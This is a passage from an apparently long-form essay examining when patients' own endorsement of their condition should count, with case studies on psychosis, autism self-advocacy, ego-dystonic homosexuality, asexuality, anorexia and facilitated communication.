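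Some patients never come to agree that they were ill. *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment* (Linstow and Urfer-Parnas, 2025) reports interviews with nine Danish patients with schizophrenia as they left hospital. None thought the detention had been wholly necessary. They said they had been angry, stressed or entirely well when detained, never psychotic.

A defender of the thank-you theory could say that these nine had not recovered. *PsychiatryOnline's Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* summarises a London study by Gareth Owen and colleagues. As the theory predicts, patients who regained the capacity to make decisions were likely to approve of the treatment afterwards, and those who didn't were less likely to. But a patient who still denies having been ill may fail the test of appreciation, and so may not count as having regained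 capacity. The finding would be more convincing if assessors judged recovery by something unrelated to treatment, such as how well a person manages money or work.

The English study gives a reason to listen to patients even when they are most unwell. Within a week of admission, 778 patients told researchers how satisfied they were with their treatment. Those who were less satisfied were more likely to be detained again within a year, and less likely to approve of the detention afterwards. Diagnosis and the severity of symptoms predicted neither. The complaints of acutely ill people therefore helped predict outcomes that symptom ratings did not. This doesn't prove that the complaints were justified, because people who dislike a hospital may avoid treatment and get worse.

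### Which self to believe

Suppose a woman refuses an injection in May because she thinks the nurses are spies. Staff give it to her by force, and in August she says they were right to do so. The drug may have restored her judgment. She may also have forgotten how bad the injection was, or months of talking to doctors may have persuaded her of their view.

The August self is the better witness on some points. She knows that the nurses were not spies, and she can compare being treated with being untreated. But she knows no better than the May self how frightening it was to be held down, and may remember it less well, as former colostomy patients may misremember life with a bag. Neither self's word settles everything. If her refusal in May depended entirely on the belief about spies, the August self has good grounds for overruling it. If she also refused because an earlier drug had made her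 too drowsy to look after her children, that reason is still just as good in August.

Advance directives let people settle some of this beforehand. While well, a person writes down which treatments she would accept or refuse in a crisis, and sometimes who should speak for her. Some people want a stronger version, a self-binding directive, which tells doctors to treat them even if they protest. In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues published an analysis of comments on this idea from 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain. About four-fifths were in favour, most of them because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

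Here, people with a condition testify that it can impair their testimony. They had volunteered for a survey, so the four-fifths figure may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general, and it is probably weak evidence about people with schizophrenia who have never thought themselves ill. But a psychiatrist can accept that the condition impairs testimony by believing these respondents, without assuming that he knows better than they do.

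Directives also seem to reduce involuntary admissions. In a French trial that Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published in 2022, researchers randomly assigned 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition either to usual care or to an offer of help with writing a directive. The help came from peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves. Over the next year, 27% of the people offered this help were admitted to hospital against their will, compared with about 40% of the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the document from that of having a peer worker to talk to.

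An advance directive can't help someone in a first episode, who has had no reason to write one. Somebody also has to decide when the directive takes effect, which reopens the dispute about capacity. A person may protest in a crisis because she has had a bad experience of the treatment since she signed. Some directives also don't bind doctors. In England and Wales, doctors treating a detained patient have generally been able to override her advance refusal of medication.

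### What psychiatrists gave up

Before DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, a clinician needed only one characteristic symptom to diagnose schizophrenia if the patient heard a voice that kept up a running commentary on his behaviour, or two voices talking to each other. The patient still had to meet requirements about functioning and duration. DSM-5 dropped this rule and requires at least two characteristic symptoms. The revisers' main reason was that such voices also occur in other disorders, so the Hearing Voices Movement deserves little of the credit.

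The old assumption that psychiatric patients are unfit to make decisions has also weakened. Courts and doctors in many places must now assess whether a person can make a particular decision, and former patients sit on American state mental health councils. The survivor movement had a larger part in these changes, since its members brought lawsuits like Rogers v. Okin and insisted on attending meetings where officials had not wanted them.

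Schizophrenia is still a diagnosis, and involuntary treatment is still lawful in most of the world, despite the UN Committee's reading of Article 12. Former patients have not disproved the claim that psychosis can impair judgment, and many accept it from their own experience. Dirk Corstens, a psychiatrist in the movement, compares hearing voices to homosexuality, as a common human variation. The comparison works for people like the 58 in Romme's survey who could cope, but less well for the other 115, because many of them would probably have wanted help even if nobody had ever called them ill.

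## Autism: who speaks for the group

Autistic activists, like some people who hear voices, have compared their situation with that of gay people before 1973. But the best-known organisation run by autistic people wanted psychiatrists to rewrite the diagnosis, not give it up, and it partly succeeded. Its critics, many of them parents, object that the activists can speak, write and lobby, while many autistic people can do none of these things.

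### A talk to parents

Jim Sinclair, a co-founder of Autism Network International, spoke to parents at a conference in Toronto in 1993. In *Don't Mourn for Us*, Sinclair (1993) says that autism colours every sensation, thought and feeling a person has, so nobody could remove it and leave the same person behind. Sinclair concludes that a parent who wishes her child were not autistic is wishing for a different child. Sinclair accepts that parents grieve, but says they are grieving for the child they expected and should do so away from the child they have.

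The step from "autism affects everything" to "without it I would be someone else" is doubtful. Learning to talk also changes almost everything about a child's life, but people don't think it turns the child into someone else. A mother can wish her son could tell her where it hurts without wishing for a different son. But the essay also told parents how their prayers for a cure sound to an autistic person, which they could not have observed for themselves.

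Sinclair wrote "we" throughout, and that "we" included children who might never speak and might need lifelong care. Sinclair's experience was good evidence about Sinclair, some evidence about other autistic people who could write essays, and much weaker evidence about those children.

Autistic people were soon meeting on email lists as well. Kapp (2020), in *Introduction*, credits the word "neurodiversity" to Judy Singer, who used it in 1998 on a list called InLv. In 2024 Monique Botha and colleagues argued that no single person deserves credit for the idea, because members of the list had been writing about "neurological diversity" since 1996. People who could not read or type could not join the list. "Neurodiversity" now refers to all variation in how people's minds work, and the movement that adopted the term campaigns for inclusion and against attempts to cure autism. It does not deny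 that autism brings difficulties. Kapp writes that activists support therapies that build skills such as language, and would be happy to cure conditions that often accompany autism, such as epilepsy and anxiety.

### Lobbying the authors of DSM-5

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) began lobbying the DSM-5 working group on autism in 2009. Ne'eman and Kapp, who led the campaign, later described it in a book that Kapp edited. They looked for ways to pressure the American Psychiatric Association and found none, so they relied on personal contacts and research. They sought out members of the working group at conferences, and some passed them drafts of the criteria.

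The working group planned to merge autistic disorder, Asperger's syndrome and a catch-all category called PDD-NOS into one diagnosis. ASAN supported the merger because clinicians applied the three labels inconsistently and some services accepted one label but refused another. Many other autistic people opposed it. Michael John Carley, who led an organisation for people with Asperger's, said he would find it hard to call himself autistic, a word he associated with people who might need "adult diapers". Ne'eman and Kapp also had Asperger's diagnoses, but did not see why they deserved more protection from stigma than other autistic people.

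ASAN wanted to keep the diagnosis because it helps people get services, special education and legal protection from discrimination, and helps some adults make sense of a lifetime of isolation. ASAN agreed with psychiatrists that autism is a real neurological difference. Its main worry was that the new criteria would exclude people. In a preliminary study, a former chair of the previous edition's working group estimated that about 75% of people with Asperger's and 85% of those with PDD-NOS would no longer qualify.

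ASAN's main requests fared as follows:

| Request | Outcome in DSM-5 |
|---|---|
| Recognise that people learn to hide their traits | Accepted, in wording close to ASAN's |
| Allow diagnosis from past as well as present traits | Accepted |
| Leave out criteria for "recovery" | Accepted |
| Drop the severity scale | Refused, but the scale now describes need for support and no longer mentions "fixated interests" |
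| Require two of three kinds of social difficulty | Refused; all three are necessary |
| Attach a new "social communication disorder" to the autism spectrum | Refused |

This account comes from the lobbyists, who had reason to overstate their influence, but other people confirm parts of it. The chair of the working group credited Ne'eman with the argument that someone who walks well with a crutch still needs the crutch, which led the group to describe severity as need for support. The evidence of the lobbyists' influence is less clear on hidden traits, because members of the group were already discussing the problem in their own terms and might have dealt with it anyway.

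ASAN achieved this with very little testimony. One of its policy briefs had 216 citations, and Ne'eman assured the working group's members that he would make only practical and research-based arguments, never political ones about identity. When he suggested that clinicians give more weight to what adults say about themselves, one member objected that large numbers of people were seeking the diagnosis to escape legal, work or marital problems. The working group named Ne'eman as an adviser only after it had settled the criteria.

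Some of what ASAN feared happened anyway. Ne'eman and Kapp cite studies in which the new criteria excluded between 4% and somewhat more than 10% of children who would have qualified under the old ones. The manual says clinicians should not use the severity levels to decide who gets services, but Australia's disability insurance scheme usually turns away autistic people at the lowest level.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

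Difficulty with social communication is central to the diagnosis of autism, and most psychologists have looked for its cause inside the autistic person. Milton (2012), who is autistic, argues in *On the ontological status of autism* that the difficulty arises between people who experience the world differently. He calls this the "double empathy problem" because each side fails to understand the other. Non-autistic people often misjudge what an autistic person is thinking, but they seldom notice, since most people they meet are like them. He suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than its members understand them, because they have had to live in it.

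Milton reported no experiment, but if he is right that the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, two autistic people should communicate as well as two non-autistic people, and mixed pairs should do worst. If autistic people simply communicate badly, pairs of autistic people should do worst instead.

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of the game of telephone. The researchers put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person in each chain a 30-detail story about a bear, and each person retold it to the next. On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in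 the mixed ones.

The averages fit Milton's prediction. Crompton and colleagues also say that the mixed chains lost details faster, but in their regression the mixed chains lost them more slowly, at about 1.6 details per retelling compared with about 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. The mixed chains did worse on average because they started lower. According to the regression, the first person passed on about 14 details in a mixed chain and 20 in a non-autistic one.

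The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and knew that the chain was mixed. As Crompton and colleagues suggest, these three people may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, which would be a kind of mismatch. They may also just have had worse memories. When the researchers scored everyone as a percentage of what the first person in their chain had recalled, the mixed chains still did worst, at 52% compared with 59% and 64%. But one forgetful person lowers the score of everyone further down the chain, and the analysis treated the 72 scores as independent. Three chains of each kind are too few to rule out chance.

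In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. A journal had accepted their hypotheses and methods before they collected the data. They used chains of six people, added a factual text, and did not tell some participants whether the others were autistic. Their analysis also accounted for how each person's score depends on the chain.

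This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model without chain type by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual text. The autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted. The difference was about three details over the whole chain and was barely significant (p = 0.042).

Participants also rated their rapport with each other on a scale from 0 to 500. People who told the story or text in non-autistic chains gave ratings 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Crompton and colleagues write that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, but the tellers in autistic chains gave ratings only 3 points higher than those in mixed chains.

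The larger study counts against both predictions. Autistic adults passed information to each other about as well as other adults did, which is hard to explain if they have a general inability to communicate. But mixing the groups did not make this worse, so the study doesn't support the idea of a mismatch. Retelling a story is very different from a job interview or a quarrel, where the mismatch may matter more. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had people teach each other to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog, and again found no difference between chains. They tested 310 people at the same three sites, possibly including many of the same volunteers, so their result may not be independent.

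Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, complain that researchers have defined the idea so loosely that it is hard to derive predictions from it, and they warn clinicians against applying it yet. The chain experiments partly answer the complaint, since the researchers did derive a prediction, though it failed in the better study. They had expected it to succeed and published the failure, which is a good reason to trust them. Crompton and colleagues cite other evidence that misunderstanding runs both ways, including studies in which non-autistic people struggled to read autistic people's facial expressions and overestimated how egocentric autistic people were.

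### Rocking, flapping and looking normal

Many autistic people rock back and forth or flap their hands, which they call "stimming", short for self-stimulation. The diagnostic manual counts such movements as symptoms. In a 2019 study, Kapp and colleagues asked 32 autistic adults about stimming. The adults said it calmed them or helped them express strong feelings, and they objected to treatment meant to stop it.

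The claim that stimming steadies people's emotions is a causal one, and researchers could test it by comparing how distressed people become when they are free to move and when they try to keep still. We can learn little from the interviews about children who hurt themselves by banging their heads.

If stimming does help, a therapy that stops it could make a child look better while she feels worse. Ivar Lovaas, the psychologist who developed an intensive behavioural therapy for autistic children, aimed to make them indistinguishable from their peers. But an observer who watches only a child's behaviour cannot tell whether she has lost her autistic traits or learned to hide them, which autistic people call masking. Ne'eman and Kapp report that clinicians had declared several ASAN members "recovered" in childhood, and that some were later diagnosed again.

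A trial of such a therapy should therefore measure masking as well as visible traits. In 2019 Laura Hull and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures masking by asking adults to rate 25 statements about how they hide or compensate for their traits. In 2018 Sarah Cassidy and colleagues found that autistic adults who reported more masking also tended to score higher for risk of suicide. Masking may contribute to that risk, or hostile surroundings may increase both masking and despair.

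Crompton and colleagues suggest that masking could explain their surprising result, if autistic people in the mixed chains worked hard to fit in. This is possible, and it might reconcile the result with the mismatch theory, but they did not measure masking.

### The case for "profound autism"

*Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026) quotes a father, James Terminello, who says that anyone able to challenge autism research "is not autistic on a scale that I care to recognize". Under this rule, no autistic person's testimony could count against his view. AASPIRE's grant reviewers reasoned the same way.

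A better argument from parents and clinicians concerns who gets attention. In 2021 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need lifelong, round-the-clock care. Matthew Siegel, Catherine Lord and their co-authors, whose 2026 paper Pitney quotes, say that most recent research and media portrayals have focused on autistic people with strong language and cognitive abilities. A mother whose adult son cannot speak, has seizures and injures himself will find little help in that research.

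The make-up of the diagnosed population has also changed. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that between 2000 and 2016 the American rate of profound autism rose from about 3 to 5 children per 1,000, while that of milder forms rose from 4 to 14. The share of autistic children with profound autism therefore fell from roughly 43% to 26%. Wider diagnosis brought in people who could speak for themselves, and they helped change what the public understands by "autism". Parents of children with profound autism have reason to fear that the public no longer thinks of their children when it hears the word.

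Self-advocates object to the label more than to the extra help. Kapp (2023), in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"*, argues that people who speak very little can still communicate, especially with responsive partners, and that standard intelligence tests often miss what they can do. He thinks they can advocate for themselves, though other people may support or frustrate their attempts. Kapp also points out in his earlier introduction that some activists, or their children, have intellectual disabilities or do not speak. ASAN's experience with the severity scale gives self-advocates another reason for concern, because officials can deny help to some people by using a label meant to direct it to others.

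Kapp is right that silence is a poor guide to understanding. *Autistic language abilities are vastly more complex than "verbal" or "nonverbal"* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 62,000 autistic people which found that assessing what someone understands separately from what they can say gives a more accurate picture. Some people whom clinicians call "minimally verbal" may therefore have views that nobody has worked out how to ask for. But the existence of activists who do not speak does not show what other people who do not speak want. Testimony must also be in the person's own words, which was in doubt with facilitated communication, a method in which a helper supports the person's hand as they type.

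The size of the group depends heavily on the definition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first counted children who spoke little or not at all, or who had an IQ below 50. *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Children With Profound Autism* reports that 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds met that definition. The CDC lowered its estimate to nearly 17% in October 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026). It now also requires that a child's everyday skills be far below those expected for their age, which Siegel says contributed to the drop. Doctors also revise the threshold for high blood pressure, so a change of ten percentage points doesn't prove that the category is useless. But researchers who use different definitions may be describing quite different children.

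In 2026 profound autism is a term used in research and administration, not a separate diagnosis. Siegel, Lord and their co-authors have proposed a standard research definition using a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. The wider argument about the spectrum continues. In August, Carey's *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (2026) reported that the psychologist Uta Frith, who has studied autism for 60 years, had called for an overhaul of the definition of autism. IFLScience's *Autism Diagnosis Risks “Losing Its Meaning," Says Veteran Researcher* (2026) reported widespread opposition to her proposal.

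### A majority of those who answer

Surveys may be a fairer way to find out what autistic people want than listening to organisations, but their results can depend on who replies. In 2014 Elizabeth Pellicano and colleagues reported that autistic adults, families and professionals in Britain mostly wanted research that would make a difference to daily life, but much of the funding went elsewhere. Kapp reports near-universal support for teaching children practical skills and for parents learning to communicate in their child's way, even among parents who want a cure and autistic people who do not. This agreement is less likely to depend on who replied, because the groups disagree about so much else.

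Kapp and colleagues surveyed 657 people online in 2013, including autistic people, relatives and people with no connection to autism. Autistic respondents were more likely to see autism as a positive identity that needs no cure, and so were respondents who had heard of neurodiversity. The movement may have changed people's minds, or people who already thought this way may have been more likely to come across it. In either case, a survey that recruits through autistic organisations will probably overstate opposition to a cure among autistic people in general.

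Research volunteers also differ from other autistic people in other ways. Of the 154 autistic adults in the study by Wilks and colleagues, only 15% were men, although clinicians diagnose autism much more often in boys than in girls. Nearly a third were non-binary, eight were Black, and the average IQ was 116. According to the *Review-Journal*, 37% of Black autistic children have profound autism, well above the average for all autistic children, so a sample with few Black people and no nonspeaking people underrepresents two overlapping groups.

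Suppose a region has 1,000 autistic adults, and a survey advertised mainly by autistic organisations asks whether they oppose a cure.

| | Adults | Oppose a cure | Answer the survey | Answer and oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in autistic organisations | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| Not active, but able to answer | 600 | 240 | 60 | 24 |
| Unable to answer | 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 470 | 160 | 114 |

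Of the 160 people who answer, 114 (71%) oppose a cure, but only 47% of the whole group do. A minority view therefore appears in the survey as a large majority, even though everyone who answered was honest.

Most of the error in the example comes from people who could have answered and didn't, although critics of the movement usually blame this kind of error on the absence of people who cannot speak. If all 800 who were able to answer had done so, opposition would have been 52.5%, much closer to the true figure. People with profound autism can change the result of a close vote but not a lopsided one. If they make up 17% of the group, a view that more than about 60% of the others hold is a majority view even if nobody with profound autism shares it.

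Researchers can reduce the larger error by drawing names at random from clinic or school records and following up with people who do not reply, though this would miss adults without a diagnosis. They should also report answers separately for people with different needs, because a single percentage for all autistic people hides the disagreement that matters most to parents.

The third row of the table is harder to fill in. The figure of 50 is valid only if people who cannot answer have a view about a cure, and some of them may not understand the question. Neither parents nor activists can supply the person's own endorsement. For these people, better evidence comes from smaller things, such as which places and activities they seek out, what makes them cry or hurt themselves, and whether that changes when someone turns off a loud fan or treats a toothache.

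## Cases where endorsement pointed the wrong way

For 14 years, American psychiatrists let gay people's endorsement of their own orientation decide whether they had a disorder. When psychiatrists stopped listing homosexuality as a disorder in 1973, they added "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people attracted to their own sex who, in the wording that Soulforce reproduces, were "disturbed by, in conflict with, or wish to change" their orientation. Two gay men with the same desires and the same kind of life could now get different verdicts if only one of them disowned his desires.

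### A diagnosis that depended on the patient's opinion

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* changed the diagnosis to "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality that a person experiences as foreign to the self. Its criteria required the patient to want more heterosexual desire and to have a pattern of homosexual arousal that he "explicitly states has been unwanted and a persistent source of distress". Clinicians were supposed to ignore a brief wish to change in someone who had only just realised he was gay.

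The same entry contained a good argument against the diagnosis. *Slow Fade* (Aiken and Newsome, 2023) quotes a passage saying that many people with the disorder eventually gave up the wish to be heterosexual and accepted themselves, apparently with the help of other gay people. Those who had been exclusively homosexual rarely became heterosexual on their own. Even by the manual's own rule, a gay man who accepted himself had nothing left to treat, unlike a paralysed man who accepts his paralysis but still can't walk.

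Disowning one's homosexuality was also a poor sign of a lasting condition. Herek's *Facts About Homosexuality and Mental Health* (2012) points out that many gay people went through an early phase that could have fitted the diagnosis, because prejudice was so common. Drescher recalls critics asking whether black people unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were mentally ill too. Clinicians could already diagnose depression or anxiety in a miserable gay man, as they would in a miserable short one, which weakens the possible defence that the distress was real and deserved treatment.

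The psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis from the 1987 edition of the manual, and the American Psychological Association urged its members that year not to use it. Until 2013, however, the manual still listed "persistent and marked distress about sexual orientation" as an example under a catch-all category. Aiken describes using the association's 1998 statement against conversion therapy to challenge a senior colleague who thought a suicidal lesbian patient's orientation was part of her disorder. The colleague came back the next day with the manual open at the line about distress, although the patient was distressed because her girlfriend had left her.

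The World Health Organization adopted a diagnosis similar to ego-dystonic homosexuality in 1990, three years after the Americans had dropped theirs. Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014) assessed the WHO's diagnosis for the organization in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*. They found no reviewed publication after 1995 that mentioned ego-dystonic homosexuality. They also noted that poverty is unwanted and distressing, yet the WHO does not class distress about it as a mental disorder. The WHO left the diagnosis out of the next edition of its disease classification.

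The rule also fails in the other direction. If a trait is a disorder only when the person disowns it, a paedophile who is content with his desires has no disorder. Aiken and Newsome report that paedophiles regularly lobby the American Psychiatric Association on this ground, and that Spitzer, who wrote the 1973 rule, never accepted their argument. Their contentment may be sincere, but the people at risk are children, and a man can't endorse his desires on their behalf.

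### The exception for asexual people

DSM-5 uses a person's attitude differently. It has diagnoses for men and women who are distressed by having little or no sexual desire. But according to the text quoted in *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder and asexuality* (2020), the clinician does not make the diagnosis if a man's low desire is explained by "self-identification as an asexual" (someone who feels little or no sexual attraction to others).

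Because the diagnosis already requires distress, the exception matters only for someone who is distressed and also identifies as asexual. For example, a man who has never wanted sex may be content with that but miserable because his wife is about to leave him over it. Under a rule like the one from 1980, his misery could have been grounds for diagnosing his lack of desire as an illness. The exception lets him say that his lack of desire is part of who he is and that the problem lies elsewhere.

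Asexual people helped bring this about. Scientific American's *Asexuality Is Finally Breaking Free from Medical Stigma* describes how the Asexual Visibility and Education Network (AVEN), an online community, reviewed the literature, interviewed seven researchers and sent a report to the committee revising the manual. Under the older criteria, a person could qualify for the diagnosis because a partner was upset. Lori Brotto, a psychologist on the committee, found AVEN's report consistent with her own comparisons of asexual people and patients with low desire. AVEN did not ask the committee to remove the diagnosis, which many asexual people thought was useful for others.

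A person can claim the exception only if she knows the word "asexual". Megan Carroll, now a sociologist, spent 12 years asking doctors and therapists why she did not want sex. She changed antidepressants several times, and one of them made her heart race. In 2016 she came across a Facebook comment about varieties of asexuality and recognised herself. Her desires had hardly changed, but a clinician applying the rule a week before she read the comment might have reached a different verdict from one applying it a week after. Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, and a clinician can reduce it by mentioning asexuality to the patient. Brotto says some of her patients needed many months to work out whether the description fitted them.

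Researchers can also test whether the word "asexual" marks anything besides a preference for a kinder label. Brown, Peragine and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive processing of sexual cues in asexual individuals and heterosexual women*, tracked the eye movements of 42 asexual people and 25 women with the low-desire diagnosis as they looked at pairs of pictures. One picture showed a couple having sex, and the other showed a clothed couple doing something ordinary. The women with the diagnosis looked longer at the sexual pictures, but the asexual participants did not. The difference held even for the nine women who had never had much desire, whose histories most resemble those of asexual people.

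Many asexual people therefore seem to differ from these patients in more than attitude. But the nine women rated sex itself about as negatively as the asexual participants did, and a clinician can't determine which group one patient belongs to from a test that separates group averages. Some asexual participants may also have looked away from the sexual pictures out of disgust.

Ordinary people seem to give a person's attitude a more modest role. In *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025) had 392 Americans read about someone with unusually high or low desire who either did or didn't mind it. Participants were more willing to approve medical treatment if the person minded (mean ratings of 3.92 against 3.24). They were also more likely to call the condition a disorder, but that effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for how much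 they thought something in the person was malfunctioning.

This division is sensible because whether someone minds a trait is an excellent reason to offer or withhold help, but only indirect evidence about whether the trait is a disorder. What people say can also be an unreliable guide to what they want.

### Two hundred people who said they had changed

In 1999, Christians who said therapy had freed them from homosexuality interrupted a meeting of the American Psychiatric Association. Spitzer listened to them, as he had to gay activists in 1972, and decided to study people who made the same claim. He interviewed 143 men and 57 women by telephone for about 45 minutes each. Herek (2012), in *Attempts To Change Sexual Orientation*, reports that Spitzer judged 66% of the men and 44% of the women to have achieved "good heterosexual functioning". He published the study in 2003, and groups that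 promoted such therapy cited it for years.

The sample made this result almost inevitable. Participants had to report a shift of at least 10 points on Spitzer's scale of sexual attraction, and Psychiatric News' *Spitzer Issues Apology for Study Supporting Reparative Therapy* (2012) says the change had to have lasted five years. Spitzer interviewed 274 people to find 200 who qualified. About two-thirds came to him through religious "ex-gay" ministries or an association of therapists who offered the treatment, and 78% had already spoken publicly in favour of it. Only about 40% had been attracted exclusively to their own sex beforehand.

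Many of these people belonged to churches that condemned homosexuality, and some had built careers on having left it. They had strong reasons to tell Spitzer that they had changed, and to believe it. The same was true of the ministries' leaders. John Paulk had appeared on the cover of *Newsweek* as a man who had gone straight, but he lost his post as chairman of the ex-gay organisation Exodus after someone photographed him in a gay bar in 2000.

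Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder studied 202 people who had tried to change their sexual orientation through therapy, and 178 of them (88%) said the attempt had failed. Only six reported what the researchers counted as a shift to heterosexuality. This sample was also biased, because the early advertisements asked for help in documenting the damage such therapies do. Neither study can be used to estimate how often people change, because the success rate depends heavily on where researchers advertise for participants.

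In a 2012 letter to the journal, Spitzer wrote that there had been "no way to determine if the participants' accounts of change were valid", and he apologised to gay people for making unproven claims. He withdrew the conclusion, but the paper has not been retracted. He told Psychiatric News that he had had doubts from the start, especially after reading the 26 commentaries printed with the study, most of them hostile. He had no new data. Spitzer decided to explain his doubts himself because a journalist who had been through the therapy as a teenager was about to publish them.

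Spitzer could have taken the ordinary precautions of recruiting people before they began therapy, following all of them, including those who quit, and using some measure besides their own reports. A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the few studies that met minimal standards and concluded in 2009 that lasting change was uncommon. Most of that research dated from the 1970s, so Spitzer could have read it before he began his telephone interviews.

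Spitzer's critics could question his participants' accounts without accusing them of lying. The participants could say what they felt that day, but "therapy made me heterosexual" is also a claim about what they felt before and what caused the change. In 1973, by contrast, gay activists needed only to show that some gay people were well.

### Anorexia and the wish to stay ill

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food until they are dangerously thin, and many defend doing so. In a study published in 2003, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten young British patients. Most did well on the MacArthur test of competence, showing that they understood the facts and could reason about them. But some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive, and one said that her whole personality would be different without anorexia, which is much the same as what Jim Sinclair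 says of autism.

The endorsement is often ambivalent. In 1999 Lucy Serpell and colleagues asked 18 patients to write two letters to their anorexia, one as a friend and one as an enemy. Many thanked it for making them feel protected, but also complained that it had lost them friends and harmed their health. Someone who read only the friendly letters would conclude that the patients wanted to keep the disorder.

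Starvation itself may be part of the reason. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys underfed 36 healthy volunteers in Minnesota for six months, until they had lost about a quarter of their weight. They became depressed and withdrawn and thought constantly about food. The men had no eating disorder, so the changes must have come from hunger. But they longed to eat, which suggests that starvation can narrow a person's thinking without making them love thinness, so something else has to explain the endorsement.

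The natural check is to restore the patient's weight and ask again. Angela Guarda and colleagues did something close to this in a 2007 study of 139 American inpatients with eating disorders. On arrival, 46 denied that they needed to be in hospital. Two weeks later, 20 of the 46 said they had needed it. Two weeks is too short for full recovery, and a patient who wants to go home has a reason to agree with the staff. In an earlier study in Iowa, most of the patients whom courts had committed for treatment also later said it had been necessary.

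Recovered patients say that they used to endorse something harmful and now see it clearly. Spitzer's participants, who said they had left homosexuality, made the same claim. The resemblance is awkward because if later testimony settles the question for the patients, it ought to count for Spitzer's participants too.

Anorexia differs from homosexuality in the evidence that doesn't come from testimony. People with anorexia die at nearly six times the rate expected for their age, according to a 2011 review by Jon Arcelus and colleagues, and social acceptance would not prevent those deaths. A doctor can measure a patient's weight and heart rhythm without relying on her opinion of them. Gay men who said they were content had no comparable damage from being gay. Some people with anorexia have also organised, and since about 2000 "pro-ana" websites have presented it as a way of life. These sites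 show that a group can endorse a condition and support each other in it while some of its members starve.

A doctor can't run this check on a patient in advance without feeding her, which she refuses. He can tell her what earlier patients said after they recovered. A patient who has relapsed before can write an advance directive between episodes. In a first illness, the decision depends on other people's recoveries and on how near the patient is to dying.

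The doctor's reason for doubting the anorexic patient's judgment would remain even if she agreed to treatment. Patients with psychosis complain of a different practice, in which doctors infer a lack of insight from disagreement.

### Whose words were they?

Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication, in which a person types with a helper's support, in Melbourne in the 1970s. Douglas Biklen, a professor of education, brought it to the United States around 1990. People whom doctors had thought unable to read produced fluent sentences and even poems. Parents believed they were hearing for the first time that their children loved them. Some messages also accused parents of sexual abuse, and police and courts acted on the accusations.

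In a study published in 1993, Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested authorship with 12 autistic people and nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. The typist and the facilitator each looked at a picture that the other couldn't see. The pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different. Nobody typed the right word for a picture that the facilitator had not seen, and several typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

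Supporters replied that the people being tested were anxious or had trouble finding words. Either problem could explain wrong answers, but not why the same people answered correctly when the facilitator had seen the picture, or why they named things that only the facilitator had seen.

Most facilitators were sincere. Janyce Boynton, a speech clinician in Maine, had helped a girl type accusations against her family when a similar test convinced Boynton that the words were her own and not the girl's. She gave up the method and later campaigned against it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed in 2003 how ordinary people can make the same mistake. They asked volunteers to sense another person's answers to questions through slight movements of that person's fingers. The other person had heard no questions, but the volunteers answered most of the easy ones correctly and attributed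 the answers partly to that person.

Newer methods have revived the practice. In the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a board of letters while the person points. The helper no longer touches the person's hand, but can still move the board or give other cues. In 2018, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association warned against both the older method and Rapid Prompting. In 2020, Vikram Jaswal and colleagues reported that nine autistic people who used a letterboard pointed quickly and accurately, looking at each letter first, which suggests skill at the task. But an assistant held the board throughout, and the participants were not asked for anything the assistant didn't know.

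The podcast *The Telepathy Tapes*, which became a hit in the winter of 2024–25, featured nonspeaking people who spelled out words and numbers that only a parent had seen, and presented this as evidence of mind-reading. Based on Wheeler's test, the same result would be expected if the parent is supplying the answers.

Anyone could have run a picture test in an afternoon before the first accusation reached a court. Many practitioners refuse to run one because they think it insults disabled people to make them prove that they can think. Doctors have indeed often underestimated people who don't speak, but a failed test shows only that this method isn't conveying the person's words. Some people who began with a helper now type alone, and nobody needs to test who is writing when they do. If the words are the helper's, believing them takes away what little say the person had, including any chance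 to object to the method.

### Campaigners with a sponsor

Some advocates want low sexual desire to be diagnosed more often. The FDA, the American drug regulator, twice refused to approve flibanserin, a pill for women with distressing low desire, because the benefit looked too small for the risks. In 2014 Even the Score, a campaign partly funded by flibanserin's owner, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, accused the agency of sexism, saying that men had 26 approved drugs for sexual problems and women had none. The men's drugs were for erection problems or low testosterone, often the same substance under several brand names, and none was approved for low desire.

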